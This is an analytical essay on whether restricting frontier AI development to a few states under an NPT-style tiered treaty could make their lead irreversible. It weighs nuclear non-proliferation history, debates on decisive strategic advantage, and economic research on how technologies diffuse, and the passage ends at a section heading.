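# Could restricting frontier AI to a few states make their lead permanent?

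## The claim that an AI hierarchy could not be undone

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The United States and China lead in building it, and worry about what later systems might do has led to a series of proposals for international control. Many of these are modelled on nuclear arms control. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and OpenAI head Sam Altman have both cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, according to Horowitz and Kahn's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). The agency's inspections are backed by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-armed states and commits every other member not to acquire nuclear weapons.

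An AI agreement on this pattern would be a tiered regime, which lets some states develop frontier AI and forbids others to. The leader is the state or bloc that is ahead, and followers are those behind it. An excluded state is a follower that the regime bars from developing frontier AI.

Any treaty with two classes of member invites complaints about fairness, but a tiered AI regime also faces the objection that its hierarchy could become permanent. Japan and West Germany grew rich without nuclear weapons, so lower-tier status in the nuclear order did not make a country fall behind in everything else. AI, however, is useful for nearly everything. A state shut out of the frontier might fall behind in its economy, armed forces and intelligence services all at once, until no later change of policy could help it catch up.

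An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes a very strong version of this claim. It puts the monopoly of whoever wins the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) at "near infinity", in contrast to the nuclear stalemate. The article is about a race rather than a treaty, but the same worry applies to a treaty, because if first place is permanent, the states that a treaty puts there would keep it permanently.

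Horowitz and Kahn think the premise is mostly wrong. They expect today's concentration of chip-making in a few firms to be temporary, and they describe export controls as a way to gain time before competitors catch up. They also think AI's value increases continuously with its quality, whereas even an old, crude nuclear bomb transforms a state's position. However, they write that a breakthrough to superintelligence could give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage, though they regard the concept as ambiguous and unproven.

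### The argument in premises

The disagreement is easier to handle once the objection is in steps.

1. A tiered regime opens a gap in AI between leaders and excluded states, or preserves a gap that already exists.
2. Leaders convert the gap into wealth, military force and surveillance.
3. These gains widen the gap, or protect it from challenge.
4. Past some point, none of the excluded state's three remedies works: it cannot usefully withdraw from the agreement, catch up, or renegotiate its place.

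If all four hold, the hierarchy is permanent as far as the excluded state is concerned.

The gap can be measured by how many months the followers' best models trail the leaders', and by how much compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI) each side has. But this premise also assumes that the regime works, and Horowitz and Kahn doubt that it could. AI has no counterpart to plutonium or enriched uranium. Smugglers have moved advanced Nvidia chips into China in large numbers, and a trained model is software, which people can copy. If Horowitz and Kahn are right, a tiered regime would fail to keep others from the frontier, so it would also fail to freeze the ranking. A critic can consistently argue both that restriction cannot work and that it would entrench the leaders forever only by naming something that would spread despite the restrictions, such as models, and something that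 would not, such as chip factories.

Models of economic growth can help assess whether a lead in AI would make a state richer, but they can't settle whether it would give that state military power over its rivals, which is a question for military analysis. A leader many times richer than its rival may still be unable to coerce it if the rival keeps a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack.

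Most of the dispute is over the third premise. One body of evidence is the history of diffusion, the spread of a technology by trade, copying, publication, migration or theft, which has often helped followers narrow a leader's advantage. Another is formal modelling, such as RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), which distinguishes leads that fade from leads that reinforce themselves. The word "protect" in the premise matters because a lead can last without growing if the leader can see challenges coming and stop them. The argument therefore involves surveillance as well as growth.

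The record of the NPT and bargaining theory both bear on the remedies. States have tried all three under the NPT. Bargaining theory identifies what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would accept today fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. The argument also depends heavily on the phrase "past some point". The remedies still work before that point, so even someone who accepts the whole argument has reason to ask when the point comes and whether anyone would recognise it.

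### Durable and irreversible advantage

People often call a lead "permanent" when they mean that it would last a long time. The objection depends on the difference between a durable advantage and an irreversible one. A durable advantage lasts a long time, but the follower can undo it with an effort it can sustain, whereas nothing the follower does can undo an irreversible advantage.

A practical test of whether an AI lead could be undone is to ask what the follower could do, how much it would cost, and how long it would take. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme et al., 2025) argues that a partnership of "AI bridge powers", middle-sized powers without frontier models of their own, could feasibly build such models. If so, the answer to the first question is enough to show that the present lead over those countries is durable but not permanent, whatever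 the cost and delay. A tiered regime that excluded these countries would make building the models a breach of treaty, and they would then also face whatever penalties the leaders could impose.

How quickly other states can catch up matters because the leader keeps advancing. Taking ten years is tolerable if the leader's advantage grows slowly, but too long if the leader could make its lead permanent in two.

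An intermediate case is an advantage that the follower could undo, but only by doing something ruinous, such as going to war. For most purposes it can be treated as irreversible, because no government would use such a remedy. It still differs from a truly irreversible advantage, because a government that could do great damage even while being defeated has some bargaining power.

An episode from 2026 shows why the test depends on what followers can do and not just on how long a restriction lasts. On June 12 the US Commerce Department required licences for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of Anthropic's two most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An official explained that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and, to be sure of complying,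 cut off all its customers. Washington lifted the controls on June 30, less than three weeks later. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department keeps the power to withdraw access again. Because the exclusion ended by the leader's choice, its short duration is little evidence of what followers could have done if Washington had kept the controls in place.

Irreversibility in this sense is also relative to a particular follower. A hierarchy that excluded states cannot undo might still end because the leader gives it up, breaks apart, or loses to another leader. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more absolute case in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. A singleton is an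 extreme case of lock-in, where a set of institutions or rulers can keep itself in place for a very long time. The objection to tiers requires only two or three leaders who keep each other in check but keep everyone else down.

### Tiers and caps

Some proposals to restrict frontier AI have no tiers. A universal cap would hold every state, including the leaders, to the same limit. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which takes some of its method from the NPT, comes from advocates of a general halt to superintelligence development.

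The objection applies in full only to a tiered regime. Under a cap that holds, leaders cannot advance the frontier past the limit. Followers may keep advancing until they reach it, so the gap in capability tends to close.

Some of the worry remains even with a cap. The leading states would reach it first, with more chips and money, and could keep profiting from systems below the limit. If the agreement collapsed, they would start the new race ahead. Exceptions to the cap can also recreate the hierarchy. If only certain states may run a licensed project above the limit, all other states are excluded again, even if the treaty doesn't describe them that way.

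### Decisive strategic advantage

The idea that a lead in AI could be permanent is older than the treaty proposals. The standard term for such a lead is "decisive strategic advantage", from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead in technology and other respects so large that its holder could achieve "complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses the same definition and examines whether growth alone, without aggression, could produce such an advantage.

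The definition is about ability, so a state might have the advantage, not use it out of scruple or caution, and then lose it. The usual example is the American nuclear monopoly after 1945, but it is contested, because even in hindsight it is hard to tell a decisive advantage from a merely large one. In the online reading group discussion of *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while it alone had the bomb. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it.

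In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. On this view, the danger depends on an abrupt intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each better system speeds up the next. If progress is gradual and many groups share in it, rivals stay close enough to the leader to combine against it.

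In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that gradual progress does not remove the danger. Kokotajlo grants that the AI transition will resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. But at several points in the past three centuries, the argument goes, a 30-year lead in technology would have been enough to conquer the world. For example, Kokotajlo gives the Germany of 1939 roughly a nine in ten chance of defeating the entire world of about 1910. At the faster pace, the lead required would shrink in proportion, to between 0.3 and 3 years, and Kokotajlo considers leads of that length ordinary in technology.

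A project could hold such a lead without out-innovating the rest of the world combined, because it could use everything others publish while keeping its own discoveries secret. Leaks would not necessarily undo this, since information would leak at about the same rate as before while research ran much faster. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer to make a bomb. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that, in such a world, a single project would gain the ability to take a decisive advantage.

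Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). The original had conflated a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose each project makes progress in proportion to the ideas it already has, and no one shares anything. If the follower has N₀e^(kt) ideas at time t, a leader that is τ years ahead has N₀e^(k(t+τ)). The difference in ideas grows without limit, but the lead in time stays at τ. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind the first.

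If the leader instead makes only 10% of its progress in-house and draws the other 90% from public discoveries, most of the acceleration also helps the follower, and the lead in time shrinks quickly. In a hypothetical case, a follower that gains 100 ideas a year needs three years to close a 300-idea gap. If general progress speeds up tenfold, it needs less than four months. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a speed-up is almost as hard as it would have been to stretch a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century.

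Kokotajlo concluded, "My original argument was wrong." He kept the claims that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably suffice and that such leads are common, but dropped his confidence that anyone could hold one for long. The correction weakens the argument less for states than for companies. Christiano, whose view the 2019 essay had set out to qualify, agreed that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and eventually "be able to win a war handily", and that this would happen over shorter timescales as progress accelerated.

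Leads shrink on their own when leader and follower both draw on the same public progress. A tiered regime would interfere with this by stopping excluded states from doing frontier work and giving leaders a reason, even a duty, to keep their results secret. An excluded state's distance from the frontier can grow by as much as a year for every year the treaty lasts. After withdrawing, it might narrow the gap quickly, because copying is easier than discovery, but it would start from further behind.

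### What states have agreed so far

As of December 2026, no treaty restricts frontier AI, so the objection concerns both proposed restrictions and advantages that leading states already have.

The two leading countries have agreed on little so far. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and to open a channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would qualify. In November, after the two presidents met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also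 insisted that American laboratories must keep their technological lead. The Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips the same week, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

A broader agreement does not look close. Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders at the same gathering that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026), while Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

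The most prominent proposal now before governments is the "Manchester Compact", which British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for on November 30 and Britain hopes to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have grounds for confidence that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors. These guardrails concern human control of AI, and none of them divides states into those that may build frontier systems and those that may not.

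## Withdrawal, catch-up and renegotiation under the nuclear treaty

The NPT has divided most of the world's states into two classes since 1970, so its history is the best evidence of what a state in the lower class can do to change its position. One state has left the treaty, others have built nuclear weapons outside it, and many have tried to change its terms. On the whole, they have had less success than people tend to assume when they contrast the treaty with AI.

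### The two classes

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (text from UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met that condition when the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. No other state can ever meet it, so India, which exploded its first device in 1974, could join today only as a state without nuclear weapons.

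Non-nuclear-weapon states agree to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, Article IV affirms their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members that can help others develop it to do so. Under Article VI, all parties undertake to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

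Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament, and NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, notes that the treaty has no provisions for verifying it. Enforcement against non-nuclear states is much stronger. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency can report a breach of the inspection rules to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The board has found six states in breach so far.

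Under Article X, a party may withdraw from the treaty on three months' notice if, in its own judgement, "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Changing the treaty is much harder, because Article VIII requires an amendment to win a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the agency's board. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states can therefore veto any change to its own status.

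### Withdrawal

Only North Korea has gone through with a withdrawal. In late December 2002 it cut the seals on its reactor, spent-fuel pond and reprocessing plant and then ordered the inspectors out, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*. It announced its withdrawal on 10 January 2003. The broadcaster RFE/RL (2003) reported that the country declared the withdrawal effective at once, despite the treaty's requirement of three months' notice. North Korea was relying on a notice it had given and then suspended in 1993. In its statement, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal*, the government described the International Atomic Energy Agency as a servant of the United States and the treaty as a tool for disarming North Korea.

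North Korea tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009. The Security Council condemned the tests and imposed sanctions in two binding resolutions (International Peace Institute, 2010). If North Korea left the treaty to get the bomb, it succeeded, and sanctions have not reversed that. But few governments would accept the isolation that came with withdrawal.

Iran has also been debating withdrawal, from a much weaker position. The United States and Israel attacked its nuclear facilities in June 2025, while it was still a member of the treaty. Iran did not leave, but days later President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law halting cooperation with the agency, as Hutchinson reported in *After US and Israeli strikes, some nuclear experts say Iran could be more dangerous* (2025).

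A second round of attacks began on 28 February 2026, and within a month the Iranian MP Malek Shariati announced a bill to quit the treaty. It would also repeal the law on Iran's commitments under its earlier nuclear deal and support a new pact with friendly countries on peaceful nuclear technology. Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026) noted that parliament had not met since the strikes began.

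In September another MP, Hossein Ali Haji Deligani, filed an urgent motion to leave the treaty, arguing that membership now only harmed Iran. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the parliament's national security committee, answered that Iran would stay, on the instructions of more senior officials. According to Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026), Ardestani thought that Iran should withdraw only once it had a nuclear weapon, and warned that even a debate in parliament could do the country further harm.

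Iran had still not left the treaty by late November. The committee's chairman, Ebrahim Azizi, said on 23 November that MPs had bills ready and would pass one quickly if the leadership decided to withdraw. Earlier that month the foreign ministry had said Iran still adhered to the treaty, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026).

Ardestani puts the weapon before the exit, which points to the main weakness of withdrawal as a remedy. A state that gives notice before it has a deterrent reveals its intentions while its enemies can still act to stop it. North Korea went more than three years between its notice and its first test without being attacked. Iran has less reason to expect the same restraint, since its enemies bombed it while it was still a member of the treaty.

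Analysts disagree about how much leverage Iran still gains from threatening to leave the treaty. Richard Goldberg (2026) of FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, suggested that the threat carried more weight before the strikes degraded Iran's nuclear capacity. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* agreed that the strikes had set the programme back, but argued that military attacks cannot remove Iran's capability to build a bomb. Both may be right, since the attacks made it less plausible that Iran could leave and quickly build a bomb, but it could still build one slowly.

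### Catch-up

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so they built their arsenals without violating it or having to give notice of withdrawal. India and Pakistan both tested weapons in 1998.

Neither India nor Pakistan gained the legal status of a nuclear-weapon state, but India later got some of the benefits. In 1995 the treaty's members agreed that countries buying nuclear supplies should first put all their nuclear material under inspection, a condition that India and Pakistan had been trying to avoid. After the United States moved in 2005 to expand nuclear cooperation with India, many supplier states ignored the condition, as Kimball and Rydell note in *The NPT in 1995* (2020). India's catch-up led to a kind of informal renegotiation, in which the leading states treated it differently without amending the treaty.

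India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea raised the number of nuclear-armed states from five to nine, but the first three never joined the treaty and so had never accepted lower-tier status. A state inside the treaty can't follow India's path without cheating or leaving, and either would again leave it exposed until it had a weapon.

### Renegotiation

The states without nuclear weapons once had leverage over how long the treaty would last. In the 1960s the superpowers wanted a treaty with no end date, but countries including Italy and Switzerland refused to commit themselves permanently without firmer guarantees of disarmament. As a compromise, Article X provided for a conference after 25 years, at which a majority of the members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period or periods.

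The conference met in New York in April and May 1995. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, many non-nuclear states had reservations about extending the treaty indefinitely, because they thought the five-yearly reviews and a periodic vote on extension were their only leverage over the nuclear states. No more than 15 to 20 governments pushed for a shorter extension, according to an oral history from ADST, an American association that records diplomats' memories. One idea was to extend the treaty for ten years and then vote again. The Arms Control Association's *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* describes a rolling version identified by South African lawyers, in which the treaty would run in successive periods with a positive vote before each new one.

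The United States, its allies and Russia wanted to extend the treaty indefinitely, and after a long American lobbying campaign they got the extension without a vote. In exchange, the other states received commitments. According to Kimball and Rydell, the members would strengthen the five-yearly reviews, finish a nuclear test ban treaty by September 1996, negotiate another treaty on bomb material, and support a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The nuclear states also promised "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals.

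Negotiators finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never come into force. It still needs ratification by nine states, including the United States, Russia and China (Kimball, 2026, *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*). Negotiations on bomb material have not begun.

It is debatable how much leverage the critics gave up in 1995. If a state had let the treaty lapse, its neighbours would also have been free to arm, so threatening to do so was partly a threat to its own security. American officials had also argued that the treaty would continue if the conference ended in deadlock. Still, a rolling vote would have given the critics some leverage, because the nuclear states would have had a date by which they had to show progress, and they have had no such deadline since 1995.

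Since then renegotiation has largely meant the review conferences, which work by consensus and cannot amend the treaty. The last three ended without agreement. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant that it occupies. In May 2026 the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, decided not to put the final draft forward because there was no consensus. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that a major obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on the sentence, and Iran refused to accept it.

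Even a successful conference would have given the states without nuclear weapons very little. Despite their quarrels, the five nuclear states worked together during the negotiations to remove specific disarmament commitments. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what negotiators removed or weakened between the first and last drafts. One example was the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons, which had been the critics' concern in 1995. Negotiators also cut the references to North Korea's weapons programme, apparently because Russia objected.

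When a review conference fails, the treaty stays in force. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, reminded reporters that the legal obligations remained. A deadlock therefore leaves each state as it was before, either a nuclear-weapon state or a non-nuclear-weapon state, and the next conference is not until 2031.

### How contestable the nuclear order really is

The nuclear record offers plenty of reasons to doubt a premise of the objection to AI tiers, that the nuclear order is the milder case. The treaty still recognises only the five nuclear states it recognised in 1968. Only one state has withdrawn in more than half a century, and its nuclear tests brought sanctions. Another has talked about withdrawing after two military attacks on it.

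Disarmament is the only way the hierarchy could end with everyone's consent, and it has stalled. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without agreed limits for the first time since 1972. Kimball writes that none of the nuclear-armed states are negotiating any limits, and argues that none of the five recognized by the treaty can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI.

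On this evidence, a tiered AI regime might be no more rigid than an arrangement that most governments have lived with for decades.

Some of the rigidity reflects consent, though. Many non-nuclear states never wanted a bomb, or cared more about preventing their neighbours from getting one. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that far fewer states have nuclear weapons than analysts feared possible in the 1960s. That is partly a success for the treaty, and it also means that the small number of exits is weak evidence of how many states could have left if they had wanted to badly enough.

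The rest of the nuclear hierarchy's rigidity came from law, diplomacy and force. Economics contributed little, since non-nuclear states could still grow rich. If vetoes, sanctions and occasional bombing campaigns were enough to keep the legal ranking fixed since 1968, a ranking backed by the same measures and by a technology that kept enriching the leaders would presumably be even harder to change. The counter-case therefore makes the nuclear and AI hierarchies look more alike, but gives little reason to think the AI one would be temporary.

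### Why a late bomb is still worth having

The nuclear order favours latecomers in one respect, because a state that gets the bomb decades after the leaders and builds only a small arsenal still gains most of the protection nuclear weapons can provide.

Suppose a follower has 50 warheads, hidden in separate places, and a leader with thousands is considering a surprise attack. If the attack has a 90% chance of destroying each warhead, independently of the others, five survive on average. The chance that none survives is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Hardly any political aim is worth losing five cities for, so the leader is deterred even though it has far more weapons. Another thousand warheads would change little for the leader, because the follower could still destroy the same cities.

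Beyond a certain point, therefore, more nuclear weapons add very little power over a rival that can retaliate. So a follower only has to reach a level that stays roughly fixed while the leader keeps building, and an old weapon design is enough.

However, the saturation depends on the follower's weapons surviving. If the leader could destroy each warhead with a probability of 99%, the chance that none of the 50 survived would rise to about 60%. This calculation also assumes that each warhead's survival is independent of the others', but a single intelligence success could reveal many hiding places at once. Whether AI could make such an attack feasible is a separate question about the military uses of an AI lead. Not all nuclear states act as if a small arsenal will always be enough. China had one for decades and is now expanding it at an accelerating pace, according to Chatham House.

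### Whether AI has a level that is enough

If some level of AI capability were similarly sufficient, exclusion from the frontier would be much less alarming. An excluded state could reach that level late, or with permitted systems, and stop worrying about how far ahead the leaders were.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, suggest that it does not. They list differences between the two technologies, including that AI "has advantages that don't plateau". They give no argument for this, and other differences they list favour followers: AI is decentralised, often openly available and becoming much cheaper.

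Horowitz and Kahn also see AI's value as continuous, but they raise a possibility close to sufficiency. Open models that trail the frontier might be good enough for most business uses and for core military functions, in which they include logistics, predictive maintenance, intelligence and autonomous systems. States would then have far less reason to stockpile advanced chips.

That seems plausible for the first two functions and doubtful for the others. A model that schedules truck repairs well this year will still do so next year, whatever the leader has built in the meantime. But intelligence and combat are contests, so a system that finds enemy drones reliably today may fail once the enemy has better drones. The follower's position in these contests depends on the difference between its AI and the leader's, so it has not caught up if it only reaches last year's frontier.

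The same distinction affects how long a follower's knowledge stays useful. Iranian engineers who know how to build a centrifuge will still know how after their plant is gone, and in ten years a bomb made with that knowledge would deter about as well as one made now. Knowledge of how to train a frontier model goes out of date much faster. A state that sat out ten years of AI research would probably have to relearn much of it.

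Catching up is easier in one respect with AI than with nuclear weapons. A half-finished bomb has no military use and may invite an attack, as Iran's nuclear programme did, whereas a model halfway to the frontier is already useful. An excluded state that was free to catch up could therefore benefit at every step, rather than bearing the technology's risks for a long time before gaining anything from it. Because an advantage in AI is continuous, a follower could reduce it more easily than a nuclear one, but would find it harder to neutralise completely.

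So some levels of AI capability are probably enough for particular jobs, but no level is known to be enough for security in general. A state with a secure nuclear deterrent may not need that level of AI, but most of the states that a tiered regime would exclude lack such a deterrent.

### The civil-military line and other differences

The NPT's bargain also depends on being able to separate nuclear technology's peaceful uses from its dangerous ones. Klyman and Piliero explain that a country can import nuclear fuel and generate electricity in a reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium. The United States has cooperation arrangements of this kind with nearly 50 countries. AI has no comparable separation, because a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help someone design a nerve agent.

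The leaders of a tiered AI regime would therefore struggle to offer an equivalent of Article IV. If they shared the models themselves, they would hand over the capability that the regime was meant to restrict. They could instead let excluded states use the models remotely, under supervision, but then they could also cut off access, as Washington did for a few weeks in June 2026. Reactor fuel can run out too, but a country with a reactor has time to look for another supplier.

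The line between peaceful and military nuclear technology is less sharp than Klyman and Piliero suggest. They say that reprocessing plutonium has no peaceful purpose, but France reprocesses spent fuel to make more reactor fuel. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. In July 2026 Donald Trump approved a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia. Thomas Countryman, who chairs the Arms Control Association's board, warned that the agreement raised the risk of more countries pursuing enrichment and reprocessing to build up a "latent nuclear weapons capacity" (*Trump's Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal Compromises Essential Nonproliferation Guardrails*, Arms Control Association, 2026).

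That blurred edge gives a lower-tier state a kind of insurance. The state can build up civilian facilities without breaking the treaty, which shortens the time it would need to make a bomb if it ever chose to. An AI treaty that allowed excluded states to keep large data centres and train models just below the limit would give them similar insurance, but would also make a sudden breakout easier. A treaty that forbade this would be safer against cheating and much harder to escape.

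AI also spreads more easily than nuclear technology, which helps the followers. Klyman and Piliero note that moving reactors, centrifuges and scientists across borders tends to attract attention, whereas many models one generation behind the frontier are free to download. An excluded state would therefore seldom start from nothing. Chips are the exception, since the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. A follower could copy a model and still lack the hardware to train its successor.

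Both comparisons recommend other models of governance, partly because software is so hard to contain. Horowitz and Kahn favour standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Klyman and Piliero prefer limits on behaviour, and cite the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, in which the Americans and Soviets restricted dangerous manoeuvres but not the ships themselves. They also hope for AI safety technology that rivals could share, as the United States shared its electronic locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. Such rules can apply equally to every state, so they create no lower class of states, but they also leave the leaders free to pull further ahead.

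## How followers caught up with earlier technologies, and when they did not

Nuclear weapons produce nothing a country can sell, so their history is a poor guide to whether a lead in a productive technology lasts. Steam engines, electricity and computers, which economists call general-purpose technologies, are closer to AI. In 1995, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined a general-purpose technology as one that is useful in most sectors, keeps improving for a long time, and makes further inventions possible in the industries that adopt it.

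Countries that took up steam power and factory production early grew much richer than the rest, a split that historians call the Great Divergence. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, published in January 2026, considers whether AI will cause a second one. The paper identifies clear leaders already in investment, performance and adoption, but calls AI's future impact uncertain. It also describes what the Trump administration is doing to secure American "dominance" in AI, so at least one leading government would probably not see a lasting gap as a flaw in a treaty.

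### Why followers can catch up

A follower can buy or copy machines that already work, without paying for the leader's failed experiments. Capital is also scarce in a poor country, so in simple growth models an extra machine adds more output there than in a rich one, which gives investors a reason to send money. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in 1962 that the further behind a country was, the more technology it could borrow, and so the faster it could grow once it started. He also argued that latecomers found substitutes for what they lacked, as when Germany financed its industry through large banks and Russia through the state.

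A follower with a quarter of the leader's income per person catches up in about 24 years if its income grows at 8% a year and the leader's grows at 2%. If both grow at 8%, the follower stays at a quarter of the leader's income. The fast catch-ups of the 20th century therefore depended partly on slow growth in the leading economies.

The poorest countries had the most room to catch up, but for most of the past two centuries they did not grow fastest. Moses Abramovitz explained this in 1986 by arguing that a technological gap creates only the potential for rapid growth. To use it, a country needs what he called social capability, which includes education, competent firms, a working financial system and a government that doesn't block change.

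### Faster arrival, shallower use

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention. The lag was shorter for newer technologies.

Arrival is only part of the story, because a country with one telephone exchange has adopted the telephone. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, therefore separated the date of arrival from the intensity of use. If one plots the number of telephone lines relative to GDP, the curves for different countries have roughly the same shape. A late adopter's curve lies further to the right, and the curve of a country that uses telephones sparingly lies lower. In simplified form,

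y = a + bt + c ln(t − τ − D),

where y is the log of the technology's use at time t, τ is the year of its invention and D is the adoption lag. The lag affects how the curve bends, whereas the intensity of use moves a, and so the whole curve, up or down. This difference lets the two economists estimate the lag and the intensity separately.

Across 25 technologies in 139 countries, the average adoption lag was 42 years, and non-Western countries used the technologies about 47% as intensively as Western ones. Over two centuries, the lags of poor and rich countries converged, but the gap in intensity of use widened. Poor countries now get new technologies early but use them less. For example, Comin (2016) notes that mobile phones and the internet reached developing countries within very few years of developed ones.

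Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world in 1820, and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a growth model, differences in how technologies spread accounted for about three-quarters of the increase in this gap. The slow arrival of new technologies explained much of the divergence in the 19th century, and less intensive use of them explained it in the 20th. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why intensity of use diverged. Their Western group includes Japan, the most successful latecomer of the period, which makes the gap look harder to close than it was.

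*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, an update by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extends the data to 31 technologies, and its findings are more hopeful. The average lag ranges from 117 years for mechanised spindles to two years for 4G mobile networks. Developing economies still use the typical technology only 53% as intensively as advanced ones, but for 4G the figure is 135%. However, the 4G data count everyone within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. For personal computers and the internet, estimated use in developing economies is about half the advanced level or less.

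Gaps in individual technologies can close while incomes diverge, and *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, helps explain how. It found that countries' adoption levels for a typical technology converged by 4% a year, which would halve a gap in about 17 years. It also found that countries rank in much the same order for one technology as for another. A country that is slow to adopt electricity tends to be slow to adopt computers too, so as one gap closes the next opens. This fits Abramovitz's view that the obstacle lies mostly in the country rather than in the technology.

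Incomes did start to converge recently, meaning that poorer countries grew faster than richer ones. In *Converging to Convergence*, Kremer, Willis and You (2021) compared countries' income per person with their growth over the following decade, using data since 1960. Incomes diverged at 0.5% a year between 1985 and 1995, but converged at 0.7% a year between 2005 and 2015. Part of the change came from slower growth in rich countries, and Kremer and colleagues accept that the change could be temporary.

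Even if convergence continued at 0.7% a year, halving the gap in log income would take about a century. A country that started with a ninth of the leader's income would by then have a third of the leader's income.

Catch-up has not lasted for most countries. The World Bank (2026) expects that by 2028 developing economies other than China and India will have gone nearly a decade without narrowing the gap with advanced economies. It also reports that the gap between low-income and advanced economies widened by about 10% between 2019 and 2025. The bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, has warned that AI could widen it further. Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) reports that the 24 poorest economies have less than a tenth of 1% of the world's data-centre capacity. Many of the states that a tiered regime would exclude are already far from the frontier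 for reasons other than a treaty.

### Britain's attempt to keep its machines

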